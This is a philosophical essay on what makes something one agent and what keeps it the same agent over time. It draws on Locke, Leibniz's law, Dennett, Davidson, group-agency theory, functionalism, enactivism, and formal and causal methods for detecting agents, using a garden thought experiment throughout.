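# What makes an agent one agent, and what keeps it the same agent as its beliefs, goals and capacities change

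## What it means to count agents and to follow one over time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in the most general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. This includes people first of all, then many animals and, on some accounts, companies and states. When philosophers, economists and decision theorists reason about what an agent should believe or choose, they nearly always assume that we already know which agent is under discussion and that there is only one. We usually do know, because one human body goes with one agent from childhood until death. Some cases are harder, such as a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, a group of people who deliberate and act as one, or someone who at sixty wants nothing that she wanted at twenty.

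Such cases raise two questions. The question of individuation is what makes something one agent, distinct from others, at a given time. The question of persistence is what makes an agent at a later time the same agent that existed earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes the same two questions about persons. The population question is what facts make eight billion the right number, if there are eight billion people on earth. The persistence question is which of the characters on stage at the start of a story are still there at the end. The entry notes that many discussions leave it unclear which of the two is at stake.

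### Beliefs, goals and capacities

The essay *Decomposing Agency* points out that no formal definition of an agent is generally accepted, though its examples (cats, countries and above all humans) show that people manage well enough with an informal one. A workable informal definition is that an agent is something whose behaviour depends on its beliefs, goals and capacities. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, rightly or wrongly. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about or keep. A capacity is something the agent can do if it tries, such as lifting a spade or reading a map. An agent's profile is the full set of beliefs, goals and capacities that we ascribe to it at a time.

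The parts of a profile produce behaviour only together. A woman wants the hall light on, believes the switch will turn it on, and can reach the switch, so she presses it. Without the desire, the belief or the ability, she would not. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who shaped the modern philosophy of action, took this pattern from Aristotle, in which a premise about the goal and a premise about the means together make sense of the action. Many philosophers now add intentions, since a settled plan seems to be more than a desire plus a belief. A profile can include such plans among its goals.

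Philosophers disagree about when we can ascribe mental states to something. Daniel Dennett held that we may properly do so when it helps us predict what the thing will do. Most defenders of the standard theory of action, which holds that beliefs and desires cause what we do, also require that the agent actually have the right internal states, with the right contents. If a profile is only a description that predicts behavior well, the number of agents depends on which descriptions predict well, whereas if it reports internal states, counting agents requires examining those states.

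### A garden on odd and even days

Suppose an observer watches a garden where roses are planted on odd-numbered days and dug up on even-numbered days. The observer sees the roses but no faces, tools or footprints. Is one gardener at work, or two?

An observer who sees roses planted in a garden on odd days and pulled up on even days could explain this in several ways. There might be one gardener with a single goal that depends on the date, roses on odd days and bare soil on even ones. There might be two gardeners with steady, opposite tastes who work on alternate days and perhaps never meet. Or there might be one gardener whose goal changes every midnight. Each hypothesis fits everything the observer has seen, so the observations don't settle how many gardeners there are. They don't settle what the gardeners believe either, since whoever pulls up the roses may dislike roses, or may like them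 and think these ones are diseased.

John Locke described an earlier version of this case in "Of Identity and Diversity", a chapter he added to his *Essay concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He imagined two separate consciousnesses in one body, one active by day and the other by night, with no communication between them. He thought the day-man and the night-man would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato. He also imagined one consciousness acting by turns in two bodies, and counted that as a single person. For Locke, a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself in different times and places, and only consciousness makes it the same person across them. A man is a living body of a certain shape. The day-and-night case can therefore contain one man and two persons without contradiction.

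To count things, we need to know what kind of thing we are counting. Philosophers call a concept that supplies such a kind a sortal. "Statue" is a sortal because "how many statues are there?" has an answer, even if nobody knows it, while "snow" is not, because "how many snows are there?" has none. The kind also matters when we follow something over time. In Locke's example, an oak that has been lopped is the same oak as before but no longer the same mass of matter. "Agent" has to be a sortal if the question about the garden is to have an answer, and we cannot assume that counting agents gives the same number as counting human bodies or persons. Locke could stipulate what was going on inside the body, but the observer has only the roses as evidence.

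### Being one thing and being exactly alike

"The same" can mean two things. Two new copies of a book are the same in that they are exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. The book you lent me and the book I return are the same in that they are one book, even if it now has a coffee stain. This is called numerical identity, and individuation and persistence are both about it.

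Numerical identity obeys a principle known as Leibniz's law: if *x* is *y*, then whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) gives it in symbols, with *F* ranging over properties:

∀x ∀y [ x = y → ∀F ( Fx → Fy ) ]

The converse of Leibniz's law is the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things with all their properties in common are one thing. It is much more controversial and does not follow from that law.

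Three features of identity matter for everything that follows. Identity is reflexive, since each thing is itself. It is symmetric, meaning that if *a* is *b*, then *b* is *a*. This is because *a* has the property of being identical with *a*, so if *a* is *b*, Leibniz's law gives *b* that property too. Identity is also transitive, meaning that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. This is because *b* has the property of being identical with *c*, and since *b* is *a*, *a* has it too.

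Numerical identity is transitive, which rules out some tempting accounts of what keeps an agent the same. Suppose someone proposes that an agent stays the same as long as its profile stays similar enough, and that two profiles of ten beliefs are similar enough when they differ in at most one. Monday's profile may then be similar enough to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's to Wednesday's, while Monday's and Wednesday's differ in two beliefs. Being similar enough is therefore not transitive, so the proposal fails unless someone repairs it.

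Leibniz's law works well for counting things at a single moment. If at noon on day 7 one gardener is awake and another is asleep, there are two gardeners. Applying the law over time takes more care, because a gardener who is rested at dawn and tired at dusk is still one gardener. A natural reply is to include times in the properties being compared, so that the gardener of the morning and the gardener of the evening both have the property of being tired at dusk that day. David Lewis objected to one version of this reply, which treats being round, for example, as a relation between a thing and a time, because shape seems to belong to a thing on its own. He proposed instead that lasting things consist of short-lived temporal parts, one of which may be round and another square. Whichever account is right, a difference between Monday and Tuesday may mean that there are two things or that one thing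 has changed, and Leibniz's law alone does not settle which. The garden case is hard because planting and pulling up never happen on the same day, so the observer can never compare the one who plants with the one who pulls up at a single moment.

Philosophers often speak of "synchronic" identity (at a time) and "diachronic" identity (over time). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both terms refer to the same relation, and they differ only in the kind of situation in which we ask how many things there are. When friends say that a man is a different person since his illness, they mean that he has become another sort of person, and they take for granted that he still exists. The persistence of agents is narrower than survival in general. It relates an agent at one time to an agent at another, and it leaves open whether a gardener in an irreversible coma, who no longer acts,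 still exists as a human being.

### What identity consists in, and how anyone can tell

When philosophers ask for a criterion of personal identity, they usually want the logically necessary and sufficient conditions for someone at one time to be the same person as someone at another. Noonan (2003), in *Personal Identity*, calls this a constitutive criterion. Fingerprints are only evidence of identity. If a burglar left prints just like yours, a court may rightly conclude that you are the burglar. But you could lose your fingers and live, and somebody else could in principle have the same prints, so having them is neither necessary nor sufficient for being you.

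Noonan connects the question of what identity consists in to the question of how we know about it. We ordinarily take ourselves to know who is who, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies this. Without such a proof, he holds, an account of what identity consists in should not make identity unknowable, or leave it a mystery how we know it in the ways we think we do.

Two sets of boot prints in the garden would be evidence of two pairs of feet, but they would be evidence of two agents only if agents and bodies match one to one. It is less clear how the rose record bears on the number of agents. One could treat it as evidence of a separate fact about what goes on in the heads of whoever does the work. Or one could hold that once we have the best account of such behaviour, past and possible, there is no further fact about how many agents there are. Much of the disagreement over counting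 agents is about whether behaviour is only evidence of their number or partly determines it.

Three variations on the garden separate the problems that this leaves.

Two gardeners could both want roses on odd days and bare soil on even days, have the same beliefs and skills, and take turns doing the work. Can two agents share all their beliefs, goals and capacities, or would that make them one agent? The identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things with all the same properties are one thing, doesn't settle this even if true, because the gardeners may differ in some other way, such as what they are made of.

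A gardener loves roses in spring, loves them a little less each week, and by winter is tearing them out. The gardener still has the same body, but is the winter gardener the same agent as the spring one?

The original puzzle is about the number of agents. We can explain the same roses by positing one agent with a complicated goal or two agents with simple goals, and we need a reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other. We can make the comparison exact by counting the bits needed to state each hypothesis, but that helps only if simplicity is a guide to how many agents there are.

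### Why the number matters

Much of what we call rationality applies within one agent but not between two. For example, for any agent *x*, time *t* and proposition *P*, *x* ought not to both believe *P* at *t* and believe not-*P* at *t*. This requirement is violated only if both beliefs belong to the same agent. A gardener is irrational if she believes at noon that the soil will support roses and also believes that it won't, but two gardeners who each hold one of these beliefs merely disagree. Hedden (2019), in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, starts from this contrast and observes that many requirements of rationality depend in the same way on facts about identity at a time.

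Preferences work similarly. Suppose one gardener prefers roses to grass and grass to bare soil, while another prefers bare soil to roses. Neither gardener has circular preferences, but a single agent with all three preferences would, and that is irrational by the usual standard.

Leibniz's law does not let us infer two agents wherever beliefs conflict. Nothing can both believe *P* and fail to believe *P* at the same time, but a confused agent can believe both *P* and not-*P*. If every contradiction marked the border between two agents, no agent could contradict itself, and the requirement that an agent not contradict itself would forbid nothing. Any account of what makes an agent one must therefore allow a single agent to have contradictory beliefs.

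Some requirements reach across time too. Under the rule called conditionalization, an agent that learns *E* should set its new degree of belief in a proposition *A* to its old degree of belief in *A* given *E*:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E)

As usually understood, the rule applies only if the old and new degrees of belief belong to the same agent. In *Time-slice rationality*, Hedden rejects all such demands. He argues that, for evaluating rationality, two time-slices of one person (the person as she is at one moment and at another) are related much as time-slices of different people are. If he is right, persistence matters far less to rationality than most people suppose. Counting agents at a single time would matter as much as before, because we would still have to say which beliefs belong to one slice.

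In some real cases, it is unclear how many agents there are. In a talk with the same title as his later paper, Hedden (2017) listed multiple personality, split-brain patients, conjoined twins who share part of a brain, and octopuses, whose nervous systems are spread through the body. Split-brain patients have had the fibres between their hemispheres cut to treat epilepsy. Noonan recounts that when experimenters flash the word "hat" in the left half of such a patient's visual field, his left hand will pick a hat out of a collection of hidden objects while he insists aloud that he saw nothing. If he is one agent, his beliefs are badly disordered, but if there are two, each may be acting sensibly on the information it has. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* moves directly from two centres of agency to two agents, so the harder task is to show that there are two centres.

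There can also be fewer agents than bodies. Suppose several people worked together so closely that the group functioned as a single rational agent, with no visible divisions. Some would say that only one agent was left, with many bodies. Roelofs (2017) argues that the members would still be rational agents in their own right.

The literature contains four views of what determines the number of agents. On the explanation view, also called interpretationism, there is one agent for each thing that has a profile in the best explanation of behaviour. On the causal-system view, mental states belong to the same agent when they interact in the way typical of a single mind. On the rational-unity view, attitudes belong to the same agent when they fall under a single commitment to make them consistent. Pluralists such as Hedden think that there are many more agents than we ordinarily notice, that many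 of them overlap, and that our purposes determine which ones we attend to.

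## Agents as what best explains behaviour

We often predict what something will do by asking what it wants and believes. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance and contrasted it with two other ways of predicting. From the physical stance, we work from a thing's material and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its maker built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. From the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act sensibly on both. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot follow the current through its circuits and has never read its program, but she can still predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

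The explanation view turns this method of prediction into an account of what an agent is. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, illustrates it with a robot adapted from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). The robot rolls up to cylinders lying on their sides and stands them up. An observer supposes that it perceives fallen cylinders and wants them upright, so she knocks one over to test this, and the robot stands it up again. Strohmaier formulates the view as the principle that an entity has beliefs and goals if and only if an ideal interpreter, who knows all the facts about its behaviour, would successfully predict that behaviour by ascribing them to it. The calculations in the robot's processor may help us guess what it will do next, but on this view they do not make it true that the robot has beliefs and goals.

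### Real patterns and charity

Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that some patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, so agency need not be just a matter of convenience. His examples were pictures made of black and white dots, in which vertical bars show through varying amounts of random noise. One can send such a picture dot by dot, or describe it as black and white bars and list the exceptions. If the second message is shorter, the bars are a real pattern, even though the picture does not match them perfectly.

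Dennett thought that beliefs and goals are patterns of this sort in behaviour. In an earlier essay, "True Believers", he imagined Martians who can predict human movements from physics alone. They foresee every motion of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders some shares, but they miss that he could have placed the same order with different movements and the market would have responded the same way. Anyone who knows that he wants the shares can predict that he will phone if his computer fails. On this account, an ascription of beliefs and goals is correct when it captures a pattern that a predictor would otherwise miss.

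Dennett accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same noisy behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and predict the behaviour about equally well. He held that there may then be no deeper fact about which interpreter is right. If one ascribes a single set of goals and the other ascribes two, there may also be no fact about how many agents there are.

Davidson reached a similar view through language. A listener who knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes cannot work out either without the other. Davidson proposed starting from the principle of charity, by which the listener assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in plain view, and interprets the words to fit. In his example, a ketch sails by and your companion admires the handsome yawl. You could conclude that he has misjudged the position of the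 masts, but if his eyesight is good and he has been watching closely, it is more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

The same behaviour can also fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. A man who carries an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Both explanations predict that he will carry the umbrella, but an interpreter who follows the principle of charity will prefer the first because it attributes fewer strange beliefs to him. The principle also bears on how many agents there are. If an interpreter can make sense of behaviour as one agent's only by ascribing many contradictions to it, that is a reason to try ascribing the behaviour to two agents, though not a conclusive one, since a single agent can contradict itself.

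### From explaining an agent to counting agents

So far, we can use the view to judge whether a given thing is an agent, but not to count agents. We apply Strohmaier's principle to an entity we have already picked out, to determine whether it has beliefs and goals. In the garden where roses are planted on odd days and dug up on even days, the observer doesn't know in advance which entities to consider. To count agents using this view, we must let the interpreter choose what to ascribe sets of beliefs and goals to, and judge each choice by how good the whole explanation is.

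The procedure is to fix the behaviour, find its best explanation, and count the profiles that explanation ascribes. The behaviour has to include what would happen in situations that never arise, because what actually happens fits too many explanations. Suppose that roses are planted one day and dug up the next. Whoever plants them wires them to stakes so that digging them up takes hours, and whoever digs them up hides the spade afterwards. Two gardeners with opposite tastes would have reason to obstruct each other, but a single gardener with one goal for both days would have no reason to obstruct the next day's work. The best explanation therefore ascribes one profile that includes a love of roses and another that includes a love of bare soil, so there are two agents. Now suppose instead that the planter leaves each root ball in a sack for easy lifting and props the spade beside the bed.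 One profile explains the work of both days, so there is one agent.

The number of agents doesn't depend on the number of bodies. If two profiles explain one body's behaviour better than a single profile does, there are two agents, much as Locke said of his day-man and night-man. If a single profile best explains a team's conduct, the team is an agent. The number of agents is the number of things that have profiles, which leaves open whether two agents could have exactly the same profile.

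Before we can apply this procedure, we need to know how many agents there are and where their boundaries lie, because that determines what counts as behaviour. For a person, the skull roughly separates the mechanism inside from the behaviour outside. Groups have no such boundary, so Strohmaier proposes that something a member does is outward behaviour of the group only if it engages with something outside the group. When members shelve a library's books, that is the group's behaviour, but their discussion of where to shelve them is not. Suppose the planter leaves a note on the shed door and the digger reads it. If there are two gardeners, the note is a message from one agent to another and part of the behaviour we must explain, but if there is only one, it works like a memory and is part of the mechanism.

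The best reply is to record everything that happens, including notes, in neutral terms and then compare complete explanations of it all. That removes the circularity, but Strohmaier points out that an interpreter who may use all the information about a group's documents and discussions is no longer doing anything very different from someone who looks for beliefs in the group's inner workings. The explanation view remains distinctive only if it bars the interpreter from using some of what goes on inside the agent.

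### Why capacities belong in the profile

An interpreter has to ascribe capacities as well as beliefs and goals to explain what agents do. Suppose two gardeners want roses on the terrace and believe that the ladder is the only way up. One climbs it, but the other can't climb and plants nothing. An interpreter who ascribed only beliefs and goals would have to explain the difference by saying that the second gardener wants roses less or has a false belief about the ladder, and would then wrongly predict that she wouldn't use a ramp if someone built one.

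Capacities of memory matter in the same way, as a puzzle known as the absent-minded driver shows. A driver gets home by going straight on at one junction and turning off at the next. The junctions look alike, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves the road too early, and if he never does, he misses his exit. His best plan is to decide at random. If he goes straight on with probability *p* at each junction, his chance of getting home is

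p(1 − p)

which is greatest when *p* is one half, and is then one quarter. A driver with the same goal and the same map who can count to two always gets home. The forgetful driver's random turns look irrational until we include his memory in the profile, and then they are the best he can do.

### What it means to behave as if one had a goal

Dennett and Davidson left these ideas informal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) propose a mathematical counterpart in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. The full definitions and proofs are in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They call their subject "as-if" agency because they want to define what it is to treat a system as an agent without deciding whether true agents must meet some further condition. Someone who denies that a thermostat is an agent can still ask in what sense it behaves like one.

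They start with a system that receives one of finitely many sensor values at each time step and produces one of finitely many actions, perhaps at random. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after every possible history. An interpreter who knows the policy therefore knows how the system would behave in any circumstances, as well as how it has behaved.

The interpreter then imagines an environment for the system, written ε, which takes in actions and gives back sensor values. At each step this environment also produces a signal of success or no success, which the system does not receive. McGregor and colleagues call the combination a teleo-environment. It represents the world as the system supposedly believes it to be, together with what the system is supposedly trying to achieve, and it need not resemble the real surroundings at all. The system's supposed aim is to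 make success happen at least once. Write success(π, ε) for the probability that it does. The system behaves as if it had the beliefs and goal in ε when no available policy would do better:

success(π′, ε) ≤ success(π, ε) for every policy π′ in T

Here T is the set of policies open to the system. If T contains every policy, the system does as well as a perfect reasoner with those beliefs and that goal. A smaller T represents limits on the system's capacities. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver problem to show that a random policy can be the only optimal policy for a system without memory.

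A two-day garden is enough to see how the definition works. Each day the gardener either plants or digs, and this gardener always plants on day 1 and digs on day 2. Consider three things an interpreter might ascribe:

- The gardener wants roses on show on the first day and gone on the second, and believes that planting and digging always work.
- The gardener wants to rid the soil of a disease. It believes that planting roses and digging them up a day later cures the soil six times in ten, and that after any other treatment the soil recovers two times in ten.
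- The gardener wants rain on the third day, and believes that the chance of rain is one half whatever anyone does.

The probability of success for each course of action, according to the beliefs ascribed, is then:

| Day 1, day 2 | Roses for one day | Healthy soil | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, dig | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Plant, plant | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Dig, plant | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Dig, dig | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

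The actual policy, in the top row, does at least as well as the others in every column, so all three ascriptions are permissible. The wish for rain is permissible only because nothing the gardener does could help or hinder it, and a wish of that kind could be ascribed to any system. The other two ascriptions are more troubling. Under each, planting and then digging is the single best course, yet they differ in both what the gardener wants and what it believes. Watching for longer would not help, because the interpreter already knows the whole policy.

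McGregor and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A policy is the unique best one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves anything to chance. To show that every deterministic policy is uniquely best somewhere, they use an environment in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. In this way, a stone rolling downhill can count as wanting to roll exactly as it does. To show that a policy involving chance is never uniquely best, they use averages. A gardener who tosses a coin each day has a chance of success equal to the average of the four rows, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so some policy without a coin always does at least as well. This reasoning assumes that T contains all policies, so it does not apply to the forgetful driver.

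The result is evidence against the idea that agents can be recognised by a special mark in their behaviour. It also shows that the number of agents we count depends heavily on what makes an explanation "best". We could treat the garden as the work of one system with a policy for both days, or of two systems that act on one day each. If we choose two, we can ascribe a wish for roses to the system that plants and a wish for bare soil to the system that digs. Each then has the best policy for its own goal, so it is permissible to count either one agent or two. McGregor and colleagues take the system as given and leave the study of several interacting systems to future work. They also acknowledge that they cannot yet say which permissible ascription is more natural or more useful, and suspect that the answer lies in limits on the system's abilities. Others use measures of simplicity, or require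 that an interpretation stay consistent as the system learns.

Some of the slack disappears if the interpreter can hold one part of the profile fixed. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents whose goal is known. He illustrates it with an agent that must choose between two treatments for a patient, when a hidden condition determines which of them works. The experimenter sets the probability α that the patient has the condition and watches for the value at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose that treatment A helps only patients with the condition, curing them with probability *a*, and that B helps only the others, curing them with probability *b*. An agent that wants a cure should switch where the two are equally good:

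αa = (1 − α)b

If the agent switches at α = 1/3, it is acting as if *a* were twice *b*, so we can infer part of what it believes from what it does. Richens and Everitt show that, under certain conditions, the same method recovers an approximate model of everything in the environment that bears on the goal, provided the agent chooses nearly as well as possible under a wide range of interventions. Davidson's interpreter similarly holds beliefs roughly fixed and solves for meanings. Both inferences depend heavily on their assumptions, and Levine notes that without further assumptions behaviour cannot determine both the goal and the beliefs.

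### Useful explanations and true ones

People find it useful to say that a virus wants to spread or that a car doesn't like the cold. Why should the usefulness of attributing beliefs and goals to a system ever show that it has them?

Christopher Peacocke challenged Dennett with the example of a human body that has no brain. A radio transmitter controls its nerves, and a computer on Mars works out what the body should do, so that it behaves like an ordinary person. From the intentional stance, we can predict the body's behaviour as well as anyone's, yet the body seems to be only a puppet. Bruno Mölder, who defends the explanation view, replies that everyday psychology does not apply to everything we can predict with it, and that it excludes things with empty heads, just as it excludes tables. This reply gives the intuitive answer, but it relies on looking inside the head, which the view was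 supposed to make unnecessary. A defender might do better to say that there is one agent here, made up of the body and the computer together, and that we have misjudged its extent.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers the general worry by treating a good intentional explanation as evidence of agency. Dennett wrote that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system, but List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. A driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, though the ability does not consist in having the licence. Similarly, physicists take the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity exists. If we cannot explain a system's behaviour without attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have the same sort of reason to think that it really has them.

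List also answers the critic who says that the system is really just a mechanism, arguing that a lower-level description is no argument against agency at a higher level. A person can be correctly described as a mass of firing neurons, and it can still be true that she went to the polling station in order to vote. Software engineers likewise describe the same computer as electricity in microchips and as a running application, and they could not do their work without the second description.

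This is a good defence of the claim that agents are real, but it changes the claim about how many there are. If the best explanation is only evidence, the best one available could include two profiles even though there is one agent, just as a good physical theory may turn out false. A defender of this view would then have to say what further fact settles the number, and the obvious place to look is inside the system. Dennett's own version needs no further fact, but it brings back the indeterminacy that he accepted where two explanations tie. Strohmaier uses the case of two committees with the same members to argue that such indeterminacy is hard to accept for groups, since members can often tell us what the group decided when outsiders cannot.

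### Recognising a group as an agent

Groups raise another problem for the view, because it is easy to find goals in what they do. Strohmaier observes that we could predict some of humanity's behaviour by ascribing to it an intention to warm the planet, but hardly anyone thinks that humanity is an agent with that intention. List and Pettit exclude such cases by requiring that a group's attitudes fit the facts and one another, and that its actions follow from those attitudes. Humanity doesn't meet these requirements, since it also closes coal plants, which conflicts with an intention to warm the planet.

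In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), Pettit distinguishes evidence of agency that comes from how a system deals with the impersonal environment, as when the robot rights its cylinders, from evidence that comes from how it deals with other agents. Both may help us recognise a human being as an agent, but Pettit holds that in practice only dealings with other agents can establish that a group is one. The group agents we recognise can therefore all make contracts and commitments, as people can. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: flexible pursuit of purposes, the acquiescence of the members, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

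A group's success at a task is weak evidence that the group is itself an agent. A crowd that clears a fallen tree from the road has done something purposeful, but each person's wish to get home explains it. Suppose instead that a company promises in January to deliver in March, acknowledges the promise when a customer complains, and, after everyone who made the promise has left, pays for being late. Treating the company as an agent would lead us to expect this more directly than any list of its employees' private aims would.

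A defender of the explanation view can accept nearly all of this. Making and keeping a promise are behaviour too, so Pettit has told us which behaviour to look at but hasn't shown that we must look at anything else. Deborah Tollefsen, who also defends the view, similarly invokes Davidson's requirement that an agent produce speech we can interpret. The drawback of both restrictions is that a group that never spoke for itself would not count as an agent, however well it coordinated and whatever else it did.

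List and Pettit argue that a group's profile can explain something its members' profiles do not, mainly because a group can hold a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose a garden committee will plant roses if the soil is good and there is enough money. Ana thinks both are true. Ben thinks the soil is good but the money is short, and Carla thinks there is enough money but the soil is poor. A majority accepts each condition, so a committee that follows these majority judgements will plant the roses, even though two of its three members think it shouldn't.

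But Ben can foresee this. If he says that the soil is poor, the majority on that point is lost and the committee won't plant. To predict the vote, we then need to know what Ben wants and how he expects the others to vote, and the committee's supposed reasoning no longer helps to explain the result. On the explanation view, the committee counts as a further agent only if its own profile lets us predict something that the members' profiles don't, such as that it will still pay the nursery after all three members have resigned.

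## Agents as systems of interacting mental states

Suppose Ana wants to buy roses today and Ben believes the nursery is open. Neither goes, because Ana thinks it is closed and Ben has no interest in roses. If one person had both the desire and the belief, she would probably drive there. On the causal-system view, a desire and a belief belong to the same agent when they are disposed to work together to produce action. The number of agents then depends on which mental states can combine with which, so we have to look at what produces behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

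### Shoemaker's criterion

The view goes back to Locke, who held that a person extends as far as a single consciousness does. Its best-known modern defender is Sydney Shoemaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the many philosophers who think that our survival over time consists in some kind of psychological continuity. Shoemaker also asked what unites one person's mental states at a single time.

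Shoemaker's answer relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. A belief joins with desires to produce action and with other beliefs to produce new ones. For example, the belief that the nursery is open and the belief that Carla works there whenever it is open lead to the conclusion that Carla is at work. We therefore have to mention other states of the same person to describe what a belief does. Shoemaker used this to explain what it is for states to belong to the same person. Roughly, two states belong to one mind when their connections dispose them to produce the joint effects that such states have in a single mind.

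This sounds circular, since the definition mentions a single mind. Functionalists usually reply by describing the whole pattern of states at once, much as we can define a lock and a key by how they fit each other. Some states arise from perception, others set goals, and together they lead to new states and to action. Any collection of states that fits this pattern is a mind.

The criterion concerns what mental states are disposed to do because most of our beliefs are not in use. Ana's belief that Lisbon is in Portugal has never interacted with her love of roses, but if she wanted a rose that only a Lisbon breeder sells, she would use that belief to work out which country to order from.

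Different people's mental states also affect one another. If Ben tells Ana that the nursery is open, she may go after all. But his belief influences her only because he chooses to say something and she hears it, understands it and trusts him. Ana's own beliefs can influence each other without any of these steps. A defender of the causal-system view needs this difference, because without it any two people who talked to each other would start to merge into one agent.

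### Counting bodies and self-sustaining systems

A simpler approach is to count organisms, with one agent for each living thing that acts. This criterion gives a definite answer in nearly every case without any theory of the mind, and animalists, who hold that each of us is a biological organism, have good reason to count people this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute it even for people. Some think that two people can share an organism after surgeons disconnect its brain hemispheres, in cases of multiple personality, or when twins have only partly separated. The criterion also rules out group agents from the start. An animalist could reply that she was only counting people, but then she needs another way to count agents.

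Enactivists offer a more general account, which explains minds through the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, applies this account to groups. He argues that an agent must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings and from other systems, and that autonomy makes it an individual. A system is autonomous in this sense when its processes produce and sustain the system they make up, so that it runs down or fails if any of them stops. An animal's heart, lungs and gut keep one another working. In a company, sales pay the wages, the wages keep people at work, and their work produces what the company sells.

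This boundary doesn't depend on an observer, unlike the boundary of a workspace, which depends on what somebody uses it for. It also allows an agent to outlast its parts. A rock exists only as long as certain physical bonds hold, but an animal replaces its matter by eating and breathing, and Apple carried on much as before after Steve Jobs died. Customers are harder to place, because a business fails without them, just as it fails without staff. Lewis-Martin puts them outside the business, as food is outside the animal that eats it. One reason could be that the business needs its customers but does not keep them in existence. That is less convincing for a farm that feeds the village it sells to, since the farm does help keep its customers alive.

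Enactivists generally count even bacteria as agents, and Lewis-Martin does not make beliefs and desires central to how an agent persists. On the causal-system view, we count agents by counting systems of interacting beliefs and desires. The accounts could therefore differ on whether a single living body with two sets of beliefs and desires that never interact is one agent or two.

### Changing what an action does

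The causal-system view specifies what to look for in a system, but not how to find it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The test therefore excludes the stone rolling downhill, which an interpreter could treat as wanting to roll exactly as it does.

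Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three in a row. The mouse can head left or right, but there is ice, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

while heading left gives it only 0.3. Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will head left. It would also change direction if the ice made it slip three times in four, since heading left would then be the best way to end up on the right.

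Kenton and colleagues record such results in a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects. One layer shows a single trial, in which the mouse's choice affects its position and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. A second layer contains "mechanism variables", which represent the rules behind the trial: how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be. Arrows run from the ice and cheese variables to the mouse's rule for choosing, because a change in either changes that rule.

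Further interventions show what the mouse's goal is. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to changes in the cheese too, which shows that it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about. The algorithm therefore marks the choice as a decision and the cheese as a goal. It links each decision to the goals it serves, and treats all the decisions and goals connected by these links as one agent.

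The same procedure can find more than one agent inside a computer program. In actor-critic learning, a common way to train a program with rewards, one component (the critic) estimates how much reward each action would bring, and another (the actor) picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the experimenter changes how actions affect the world but holds the critic's estimates fixed. The actor's choices stay the same, because it aims only for a high estimate. The critic, if free to change, would adjust its estimates, because it aims to match the actual reward. The procedure therefore finds two agents. If the graph leaves out the critic, the actor's choices respond directly to the reward, and the procedure finds only one agent. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail.

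*Discovering Agents* (2022) acknowledges that the results depend on which variables we include, and offers advice on choosing them but no rule. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the definition leaves open what makes something a mechanism variable. We can draw a graph with the mouse's causal structure with or without such variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included, though the two graphs are essentially the same model. The answer can also depend on how much of a system's history we include. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room.

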